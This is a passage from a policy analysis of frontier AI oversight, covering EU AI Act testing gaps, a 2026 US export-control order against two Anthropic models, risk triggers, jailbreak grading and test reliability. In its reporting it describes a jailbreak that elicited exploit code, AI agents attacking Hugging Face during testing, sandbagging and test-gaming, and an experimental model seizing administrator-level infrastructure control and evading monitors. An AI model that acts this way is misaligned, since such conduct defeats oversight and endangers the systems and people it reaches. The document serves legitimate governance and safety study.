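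The Act also has a gap for people who modify a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they take on a developer's responsibilities only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This spares small companies that adapt a model for their customers, but removing a model's refusals usually takes a tiny fraction of that compute. Someone who published a version of an open model with its refusals removed would therefore not have a developer's duties under Article 55.

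### Internal use and testing

A model can count as being on the market even if nobody outside the company uses it. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), it does when the developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The Act's exception for purely internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk. On this reading, a company that uses a new frontier model for its own research has duties before any release. But the Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the EU, so the case for such duties is stronger if the developer's staff use the model in Dublin than if they use it only in San Francisco.

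Testing is even harder to bring under the Act. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and OpenAI's agents were being tested when they attacked Hugging Face. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament argue that the current rules do not apply to the testing phase and leave Europeans "unprotected". The Commission disagrees. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports its position that developers' duties run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. Regnier has said that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

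The notification duty supports the Commission's view that developers have duties during testing. A developer may have to notify the Commission of a model that is still in training, which would make little sense if the Act did not apply to models until launch. However, restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model presupposes that it is on the market, so the Commission may be right about those duties and still lack a clear power to stop a dangerous test. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and it is unlikely to do so until the Commission takes a formal decision against a developer and the developer challenges it.

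## The June 2026 export control order against two Anthropic models

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, but its officials have already forced a developer to take a released frontier model off the market, in about a day. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign adversaries, against Anthropic's two newest models. National Law Review (2026) called this the first known American use of these powers to regulate a specific frontier model on national security grounds.

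### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Fable 5 was for the public, and its classifiers blocked requests that looked like hacking, including many that were probably harmless. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

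Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past the safeguards. Their prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding, which also reached the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another subject, and that they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the company was answering a request for feedback, according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning, according to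 *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

On Friday morning Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other senior officials met to decide what to do. They had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof", a White House official told Cai and Haslett. At 1 pm, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls and argued that the bypass was narrow, but did not persuade the officials.

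A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. It required the company to have a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply. The restriction covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

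### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer is known to have built.

The first concession, on 26 June, was in effect a conditional release of Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply it to organisations on a government-approved list, or to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic itself. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick kept the restrictions on Fable and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited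 return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for its releases, and to report malicious activity. The detailed terms remain undisclosed. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, but gave no criteria for either.

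Anthropic also trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The company said the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but also stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for their research.

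The order's withdrawal lifted the legal restriction on both models, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only for US organisations and continued to coordinate informally with the government on wider access.

### Conflicting accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave the fullest official account in a post on X, which Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, set against Anthropic's. Unnamed officials added their complaints in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The two sides disagreed about nearly everything that mattered:

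| Point in dispute | Officials' account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| How serious the jailbreak was | It enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" | It found minor flaws that other public models can also find |
| Whether Anthropic refused to act | Amodei would neither fix the flaw nor withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |
| Whether the launch was reckless | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway | The government had explicitly approved the release |

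The public evidence on the flaw itself favours Anthropic. Its staff tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model they tried could also reproduce the exploit code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. If these results are right, the jailbreak added very little risk.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Its statement on 12 June mentioned only "minor vulnerabilities" and left out the exploit code, which the company described on 30 June. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position. The government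 has not published the NSA's assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency's analysts saw something these people missed.

Anthropic itself had decided that the model was too dangerous to give the public without strong safeguards, which gave officials a better argument than the one about a cyber weapon. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argued that if people could easily get past those safeguards, Fable could pose the same risk that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos. Even an early bypass that revealed little might have been a warning of worse ones. The two sides had no agreed standard for how severe a jailbreak must be to justify a recall.

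The accounts of Anthropic's alleged refusal may conflict less than they seem to. Amodei told officials that the jailbreak was not serious, and Fable was still online almost three hours after the 90-minute deadline passed. An official could fairly call that a refusal, while someone at Anthropic could just as fairly call it an attempt to clear up a misunderstanding with people who had not said exactly what was wrong.

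Officials already had other concerns before Amazon's call. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that suspected Chinese access to Mythos was part of the reason for the order. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned this in their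 conversations about Fable.

Some people suspected that the export order stemmed from a grudge over Anthropic's earlier contract dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon had wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while the company wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. The dispute led to the Pentagon's supply-chain designation and ended with the administration ordering all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. No US business had received the designation before, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in June. Sacks denied any link between the disputes, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export order as vindication of the Pentagon's decision. The suspicion is hard to test because officials applied no published standard against which to compare their treatment of other companies.

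### How the law works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two powers:

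- The Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said that Commerce had never used this power before.
- The regulations allow BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

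BIS imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, and BIS does not have to consult the public first. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that such a letter also does not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application does. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers. The letter to Anthropic was much broader, covering foreign nationals everywhere.

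The order could cover people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as an export to that person's home country. The rule applies to an engineer on a temporary work visa, for example, but not to US citizens or permanent residents. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to let some of its own researchers work on the model, including people who might have helped fix it.

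### Is using a model remotely an export?

Many export lawyers doubt that access to Fable is an export. A user sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or source code. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that a "release" has to reveal the underlying technology, and that potential access to technology is not enough.

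BIS had also taken this view of cloud software. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use as outside the export rules unless the user received technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website when the letter went out. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access. The House would have had little reason to pass it if members thought BIS already had that power.

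The grounds Lutnick cited also fit the order poorly. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the military intelligence provision concerns particular countries, and the firm knew of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

The best reply available to the government is that the model's output, rather than the model itself, could be controlled technology. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and some equipment and software for cyberattacks is controlled. If Fable told a foreign user how to make such software, the user would receive that information just as if an engineer had emailed it. Rozenshtein considers this argument plausible.

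However, the argument supports a ban on dangerous answers, and most of Fable's answers are harmless. To justify cutting off all foreign users, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous ones. The legal question therefore depends partly on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. The argument is also harder to use because Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

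Commerce could also point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers do this, so access to a model can eventually give away some of its technology. Ordinary software carries a similar risk, because a skilled programmer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the finished version that runs on a computer. But under the export rules, giving that version to a foreign national in the United States does not count as a deemed export.

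Commerce's case was probably stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. Its case was weakest for ordinary users, the people who might have exploited the jailbreak. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer found the government's case persuasive, reasoning that officials who fear a leak of dangerous technology should stop it first and settle the technical arguments later. That is a good reason for Congress to create an emergency power, but it does not show that Congress has already created one.

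### Congress and other developers

Members of both parties reacted cautiously. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, told CyberScoop (*Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order*, 2026) that the administration was right to treat AI's hacking abilities as a security issue but should not put American companies, allies or the defenders of critical infrastructure at a disadvantage. The committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, complained that political appointees were making the decisions instead of experts.

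On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked whether other public models had the same ability, what evidence Commerce had, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process the Act sets out for identifying an emerging technology. If the Act required that process before an interim control, the order was procedurally flawed, in addition to resting on a doubtful theory of what an export is.

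Kessler gave Congress only a partial explanation in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was CAISI's job. He did not produce a CAISI assessment supporting the order, and Anthropic had already publicly cited CAISI in support of its own safeguards.

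Asked what would make another developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in Trump's June executive order. The order's framework is voluntary, but the day after the shutdown Axios had reported an official's view that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration.

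OpenAI restricted its launch of GPT-5.6 without receiving a letter. The launch came on 26 June, the day of the first concession to Anthropic. HSF Kramer (2026) described the resulting system as a "voluntary" framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls. OpenAI's managers had just seen a competitor lose two models in an evening, but nothing public shows that officials threatened OpenAI directly.

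Five Democratic senators asked what legal authority officials rely on when they request changes to a model under threat of export controls, how they record those requests, and how a company can appeal. Their letter, reproduced in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), also warned that customers who cannot rely on American models may turn to Chinese ones.

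### What a law made for another purpose can do

In October 2023, President Biden used a different law to make developers of the most powerful AI models report the results of their own red-team tests to the Commerce Department. That law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The reporting duty did not let officials block a release. Commerce proposed detailed rules in 2024 but had not finalised them when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

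Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* argued that this discarded a tool for finding the kind of risk that later alarmed Trump's officials. The tool might have helped with other models but would probably have made little difference to Fable, because the government had already helped test Fable's safeguards and Amazon reported its jailbreak only after the launch. Officials lacked a settled way to judge Amazon's finding and respond to it.

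Export control law let officials get a very fast response. Anthropic took Fable down about a day after Jassy's call, whereas the European Commission normally has to give a company at least 10 working days to reply before acting. But the speed also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and faced criminal penalties, so it complied at once and then negotiated. A developer that went to court could have slowed the process and might have won.

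The order was much less precise because export law let officials sort users only by nationality, when their concern was what people could do with Fable. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using the model while a British security researcher lost access. Anthropic could not check them, so American companies lost access too. The order also took Mythos 5 away from vetted partners who were using it to find and fix flaws, even though the safeguards Amazon's researchers had bypassed were on Fable. A power designed for AI releases could have let officials require a new filter on Fable and leave its other functions available.

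The government also gave Anthropic few reasons for the order. Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but did not describe the flaw, and Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a potential jailbreak. A developer cannot easily fix a problem without knowing exactly what it is. Other companies were told even less and still do not know what kind of finding would lead to a similar order against them.

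Anthropic also had no clear route of appeal. Lutnick's letters did not provide for a hearing or independent review, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from the usual law for challenging federal agencies in court. A challenger can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, calling the harm to its business "existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion argued the order exceeded the Act. A week later Lutnick withdrew the restriction that Legion was challenging, which left the judge with much less reason to decide whether it had been lawful.

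## What test result counts as a serious danger

The dispute over Fable 5 was hard to settle partly because officials were asking whether anyone could get past the model's safeguards, while Anthropic was asking whether doing so gave an attacker anything new. Any power to stop or restrict a model needs a trigger, a test result that entitles the authority to act, and the trigger depends on which question is asked.

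### Three triggers

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do when testers remove its safeguards. It suits open-weight models best, because users can remove the safeguards too. It can be too strict for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, because it counts abilities that the safeguards may keep ordinary users from using.

An exposure trigger depends on what users can get from the released version with its safeguards on. For a closed model, this is a closer measure of the real danger, but the result can change as soon as somebody finds a new jailbreak. The trigger also needs some measure of severity, since a rule that counted any bypass of the safeguards would have stopped every system AISI had tested by December 2025.

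A marginal-risk trigger depends on how much danger a model adds beyond that of other available models and tools. Under this trigger, developers aren't held responsible for help that anyone can get from a search engine. But the baseline rises as developers release new models. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, none may ever add enough to meet the trigger, even though the total danger keeps growing.

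Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally approve its risk reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (outside trustees who help choose the board) must also approve a report if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose unavoidable risks anyway. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other models. Both checks are internal, so a government using a marginal-risk trigger would need its own checks.

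OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, met one trigger but missed another. The test results come from The Indian Express article *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

| Trigger | Evidence on Astra | Does Astra meet it? |
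|---|---|---|
| Capability | Without its production safeguards, it scored 100% on ExploitBench and used two zero-days in its attacks | Yes |
| Exposure | OpenAI says the general version refuses to write even demonstration attacks | No, unless someone finds a serious jailbreak |
| Marginal risk | OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% on ExploitBench | It depends on the baseline |

The marginal-risk row is the hardest to fill in. Astra scored about 20 points higher than Sol on known flaws, which may not matter much to a skilled attacker. Its ability to find unknown flaws in well-defended software looks like a bigger step. Officials would also have to decide whether to include Sol in the baseline, since OpenAI had at first given it only to a few partners.

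OpenAI classified Astra based on its capabilities and relied on its safeguards to justify releasing it. The White House also reviewed the model, and Sam Altman told reporters that officials had asked for no changes to its safety measures, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. The officials may have thought the safeguards were good enough, or that the model added little risk. Outsiders can't tell which, because the review framework is secret.

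### Who sets the thresholds in use

| Threshold | Who sets it | Who decides whether a model meets it | Can outsiders read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High and Critical levels | OpenAI | OpenAI | Yes |
| Anthropic's capability thresholds | Anthropic's board, after consulting the Trust | Anthropic | Yes |
| "Covered frontier model" | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials | The director of the NSA | No |
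| Jailbreak severity scale | Anthropic, with industry partners, in draft | Nobody has been agreed on | Yes |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical abilities, cyber abilities, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI rates a model High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open new ones. It still used both levels in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026).

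*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines Critical, OpenAI's highest danger level, for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks for them. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. In the same paper, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. By 3 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach Critical, and it released the model that day with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). So a company can respond to its highest danger level by adding safeguards and still release the model.

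The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. A model crosses one if it can:

- significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- replace the world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones;
- plausibly carry out sabotage, in a setting where people rely on it heavily, that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely;
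- do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress.

None of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, the only danger the NSA's threshold covers. A model could therefore qualify for the federal review without crossing any of the four, or cross one of them without qualifying.

Crossing a threshold also commits Anthropic to less than it once did. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risks from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations alone. It argues that the world might be less safe if a careful developer paused while others carried on. That may be true, but without a commitment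 to act alone, the threshold is a weak substitute for a legal trigger.

The federal threshold is stronger in one respect, because officials set it rather than the company that wants to sell the model. Under the June order, as printed in the Federal Register, the government can share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the benchmarks behind the threshold are classified. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that officials could publish the threshold and keep only the test methods secret. American export rules have long used public limits, such as those on the length of encryption keys. The comparison is imperfect because a company can count the bits in a key but has to run a test to measure a model's hacking ability. De Mooy therefore suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, which would at least let developers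 know when to expect a review.

### Grading a jailbreak

An exposure trigger needs a way to separate serious jailbreaks from trivial ones. Software companies have had a common scale for ordinary security flaws for years, but AI developers had none for jailbreaks when Commerce acted against Fable. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has four factors:

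- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many targets or types of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and prompting skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated level 0, however easy it is to find or use. Graders cannot lower the level, but they can raise it, for example when a jailbreak has exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software or when no quick fix exists.

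Anthropic illustrates the effect of the baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a common piece of software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. If a jailbroken model did the same thing today, the jailbreak would score 0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

Amazon's finding about Fable would probably score 0 too, if Anthropic is right that weaker public models could do everything in the report. Officials who believed the finding enabled a cyber weapon would have to give it a high score for capability gain. The scale would have narrowed the argument to whether other models can produce the same result, which testers can check.

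Still, Anthropic drafted the scale during and just after the dispute, and put its own best argument first in the scoring. A government might reasonably want a different order, or want its own staff to do the grading. Ben Hayum proposed government grading in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, published four days before Anthropic first outlined its factors. Under the proposal, CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and then grade it.

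Hayum's factors mostly overlap with Anthropic's but add "depth", which is whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation, or a long task that an AI agent carries out on its own. Depth matters for cyberattacks because an attacker may need the jailbreak to keep working through many steps. Anthropic's breadth factor covers some of this, since a broader technique is more likely to work at every step.

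### How far to trust a test

A test shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model, so a reassuring result may reflect a weak test. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Its policy page still includes that finding, along with its view that the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low (Anthropic, 2026). Government testers at CAISI made a similar mistake when they at first underestimated the flaws they had found in ChatGPT Agent.

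A result can also go out of date when attackers improve. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that red teamers had spent 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts on a defence without finding a universal jailbreak. The next month AISI developed a stronger way of searching for jailbreaks. According to CNAS, which cites Anthropic's own documentation, AISI then took hours to find a jailbreak for Fable 5 that worked on single exchanges, and days to extend it to longer agent tasks. These were different systems, so the figures don't measure how much weaker the January defence had become, but they suggest that a long record of failed attacks is weaker evidence of safety once a better attack exists.

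Evaluators can also seem to disagree because they define the same term differently, as the Fable result shows. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable. Anthropic uses the term for a jailbreak that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, whereas Hayum uses it for one that works on many different requests. AISI's jailbreak may have been broad enough to meet only one of these definitions. A law triggered by a "universal jailbreak" would have to specify how many requests the technique must work on, of what kinds, and how often it must succeed.

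Testers also run out of hard enough tests. Because Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test can't show how much more capable the model might be. Anthropic faced a related problem in February when deciding whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that the model had not, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Competent evaluators could easily disagree about such a case.

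A different kind of error arises when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour. It might follow the rules only when it expects to be checked, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't guarantee its evidence on sabotage will stay good enough, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on models that reason about how they are being graded and on models that fake good behaviour. AISI and the evaluation group Apollo Research also assessed Astra's behaviour.

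OpenAI's broader tests found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. But during internal testing, an experimental version had taken administrator-level control of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, and staff did not notice at once. OpenAI also ran tests that deliberately pushed Astra to evade the systems monitoring it, so the results are better evidence of what the model could do than of how it usually behaves. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that the company concluded auditors need methods that do not depend only on reading a model's reasoning.

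One remedy is to make tests look like ordinary work. OpenAI did this for Astra with a simulation based on its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool. A government institute would need similar usage records from the developer to do the same, which is another reason the form of access matters.

### What one warning proves, and what two prove

Because tests make mistakes, an authority needs to know how likely a flagged model is to be dangerous. Suppose that 1 model in 20 is dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. About a third of the flagged models would then be dangerous. The rates in this example are invented, and the real ones are hard to establish because nobody has a large set of models already known to be dangerous.

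Among 2,000 models, 100 would be dangerous and 1,900 safe. The test would flag 90 of the dangerous models and 190 of the safe ones. Only 90 of the 280 flagged models, or about 32%, would be dangerous. The test would be right about most models, but false alarms would outnumber correct ones by about two to one because safe models are so much more common.

If a second team tested all 280 flagged models with the same error rates, and its errors were independent of the first team's, it would flag 81 of the 90 dangerous models and 19 of the 190 safe ones. A model that both teams flagged would have an 81% chance of being dangerous.

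| Models remaining | Dangerous | Safe | Chance that one is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Flagged once | 90 | 190 | 32% |
| Flagged twice, with independent mistakes | 81 | 19 | 81% |
| Flagged twice, when half the false alarms repeat | 81 | 95 | 46% |

This favours a short pause after the first flag and a longer order only if a second test confirms it. A long order after one flag would hold back 190 safe models, and waiting for confirmation would cut that to 19. The short pause is still needed because the first flag raises the chance of danger from 5% to 32%, and a developer that publishes weights before the second test can't take them back.

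If the possible harm were a biological attack that killed thousands of people, a 32% chance might justify a long order by itself. But when a second test takes only a few weeks, a short pause prevents the same harm in the meantime and lets the authority decide with better evidence. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily in August. It restricted some work on Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level, then reached a firm conclusion within four weeks. In the same period, it paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its security and monitoring, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That pause was a response to both the Hugging Face attack and the suspected danger from Astra.

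The 81% figure holds only if the two tests make mistakes independently. If both teams use the same questions, the same grading software, or the same wrong assumption about what an attacker needs, they will tend to flag the same safe models. In the last row of the table, the second team repeats half of the first team's false alarms, and the chance of danger after two flags is only 46%. If the second test repeated every result of the first, the chance would stay at 32% despite the extra weeks of testing. A second test is therefore more informative if different people use a different method, such as expert red teaming after an automated test.

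Waiting for two flags also lets more dangerous models through, because the first test misses 10 of the 100 and the second clears another 9. If half of the dangerous models recognised the first test and behaved well, it would miss 55 instead of 10. Those models would not normally be retested, and a second test of the same kind would probably miss them again. An authority would do better to spot-check some models that passed, using a different method, than to retest only the ones that failed.

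The chance that a flagged model is dangerous also depends on the share of models that are dangerous to begin with. If that share were 1 in 5, a single flag would mean a 69% chance of danger, but if it were 1 in 100, the chance would be only about 8%. The share depends partly on the trigger, because more models will have a dangerous capability than will add much to what attackers can already do. The same test, with the same error rates, could therefore justify a long order under a capability trigger but only a short pause under a marginal-risk trigger.

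## Who must act when a test finds a danger

When a test finds a danger, somebody has to report it outside the team that found it, decide whether to release the model, warn the people it could harm, and take responsibility for the outcome. British and American law assigns very little of this work, so the table mostly describes what people do in practice.

| Responsibility | Britain | United States | What nobody has to do |
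|---|---|---|---|
| Report the finding | AISI tells the developer and parts of government | CAISI tells the developer; Anthropic has promised to tell officials about serious jailbreaks | Promptly tell a national government about a company's own dangerous test result |
| Decide on release | The developer | The developer, unless the Commerce Department restricts exports | Wait for the government's answer |
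| Warn those exposed | AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), for cyberattacks | The developer, mostly through partners it helps to choose | Warn outsiders about a danger that has not yet hurt anyone |
| Answer for the outcome | Ministers answer to Parliament for AISI; the developer answers in court | Officials answer to Congress for their orders; the developer answers in court | Explain publicly why a model went out despite an institute's finding |

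In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, described AISI's role as building evidence about AI's risks and informing government decisions, according to Parallel Parliament. AISI also works with bodies such as the NCSC, the government's adviser on cyber defence, which publish advice to businesses. A British finding can therefore reach ministers and companies that need to defend themselves, but no official who receives it can stop the model's launch.

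AISI largely chooses what the public learns about its work. The New York Times reported that it keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. When an MP asked in January which developers had given AISI early access to their latest models, Narayan declined to give a "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament. An MP who suspected a company of ignoring a warning would first have to find out whether AISI had given one.

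### Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but decided against a general release. Only about 50 companies had access at first, according to The Decoder. Anthropic said wider access would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards, as Axios later reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Six days after the announcement, AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The institute called the model a step up from earlier frontier models and found the clearest improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. One simulation is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours.

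AISI also advised defenders to patch regularly, use strong access controls, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs, and it wrote a post with the NCSC on preparing for such models. This advice was useful even to companies that would never get Mythos, because AISI expected other developers to build models with similar abilities soon.

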